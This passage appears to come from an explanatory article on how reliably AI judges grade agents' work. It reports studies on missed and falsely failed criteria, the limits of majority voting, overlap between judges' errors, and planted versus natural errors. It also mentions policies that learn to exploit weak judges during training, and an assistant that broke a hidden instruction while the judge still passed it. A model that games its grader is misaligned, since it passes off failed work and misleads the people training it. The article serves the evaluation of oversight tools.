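This kind of cancellation also happens with real data. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the work of AI agents on investment-banking tasks. Bankers checked 2,464 criteria by hand and found the agents had failed 831 of them (33.7%). The table shows results for Gandalf, a judge that opens the agent's files itself, with two underlying models, and for an older judge, Agent-as-a-Judge. The counts are averages over three runs.

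| Judge and model | Unmet criteria caught, of 831 | Met criteria wrongly failed, of 1,633 | Share reported as unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 716 | 111 | 33.6% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 809 | 266 | 43.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 535 | 159 | 28.2% |

Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash missed about 115 of the unmet criteria, but it wrongly failed almost as many that the agents had met, so its overall failure rate nearly matched the bankers'. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it missed only 22 but overstated the failure rate by 10 points. A developer who chose the judge with the closest overall rate would pick Gemini 3 Flash, even though GPT-6.1-Sol would reward fewer failures.

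### Why repeated votes don't fix a consistent mistake

A common way to make a judge more reliable is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. This works when the errors vary from run to run. If a judge has an independent 70% chance of catching a given violation on each run, a majority of five runs will catch it 84% of the time.

Now suppose the judge always catches the same 70% of violations and always misses the other 30%, perhaps because it overlooks a certain kind of swapped role. A majority vote over five or five hundred runs would still catch only 70%, the same as a single run. Because the repeated verdicts agree, they may make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

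Real judges make both kinds of error. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that repeated votes helped judges check the work of AI agents, but that nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five. Further votes couldn't correct mistakes that a judge made every time.

A second model may help more. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three strong judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and found that they overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of checks, and both are wrong on 20% of the checks that at least one gets wrong. Then both are wrong on 3.3% of all checks, which is more than the 1% we would expect if their errors were independent, but much less than 10%. They would disagree on another 13.3%, which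 a person could review.

Using two models helps less if both have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in their weak and strong judges, but two judges can make the same kinds of mistake on different answers. A developer worried about reversals should measure how often both models miss the same reversals, since overlap on other errors may not predict this.

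### Planted errors and the errors that agents make

Missed reversals may do little harm in practice, because a policy may seldom produce both an answer and its near-identical opposite, as a test does on purpose. If a capable policy gives the correct chocolate answer 10,000 times for every reversed one, a grader that scores the two equally leaves the odds at 10,000 to 1. Even a grader that scores the reversed answer 0.1 higher only lowers the odds to about 3,700 to 1 when β is 0.1. The danger is greatest for questions that the policy answers inconsistently or with a common misconception, and for rules that it often fails to follow.

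Natural errors may also be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. A policy that is wrong about one thing may be wrong about several, which gives the grader more chances to notice. But a policy that has learned a false claim will usually write the rest of the answer to agree with it, leaving no contradiction to reveal the error. High detection rates for planted errors, such as the 14 of 16 violations that three judges caught in edited agent transcripts, may therefore overstate how often judges catch natural ones.

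The two studies of agent work offer some evidence because they use errors that agents made on their own. Peng and colleagues had people label 2,458 checks of research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and coding sessions, whose records averaged about 49,400. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge labels correctly, so a judge that guesses gets 50%.

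Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge on research reports, scoring 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding, scoring 89.4%. Individual human labels scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final agreed labels, so the best judges did about as well as people. GPT-5.4 has successors, which may do better.

When strong judges failed, they mostly either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Neither error is a missed reversal. Together with the error types that Mahmoud and colleagues found, this suggests that missed reversals are a small share of judges' errors on natural answers. A developer with limited time should probably worry first about judges that accept incomplete work.

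But some natural failures resemble the small edits that break a rule. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, hidden instructions tell an assistant never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant rightly refuses, but it breaks the second instruction by explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the answer because the assistant had protected the key.

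In the banking study, the closest match to a reversed meaning is a group of 113 criteria about accounting conventions, which include checks for a wrong plus or minus sign. A wrong sign can turn a profit into a loss. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash got 10.9% of these criteria wrong, compared with 4.8% of those that only required it to confirm a stated figure. Because the group also covers other conventions, the 10.9% isn't an error rate for reversed signs alone.

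Neither study tested agents that had trained against the judges grading them, so the agents' mistakes weren't selected to escape those judges. Dücker and colleagues point out that a judge that passes failed work could teach a policy to produce more of it, but they didn't measure the effect. The rising exploitation rate under a weak judge shows that a judge's error rate measured before training can be far below its error rate on later answers.

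A developer could measure how much this matters for a particular policy using answers that training already produces. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 answers to every prompt. Another model or a person could search such a set for answers that contradict each other on the main point and decide which are right. The frequencies of the right and wrong answers would give the starting odds, and the difference between the grader's scores for them would give the reward gap. This would also test graders on reversals the policy wrote itself, which none of these studies has done.
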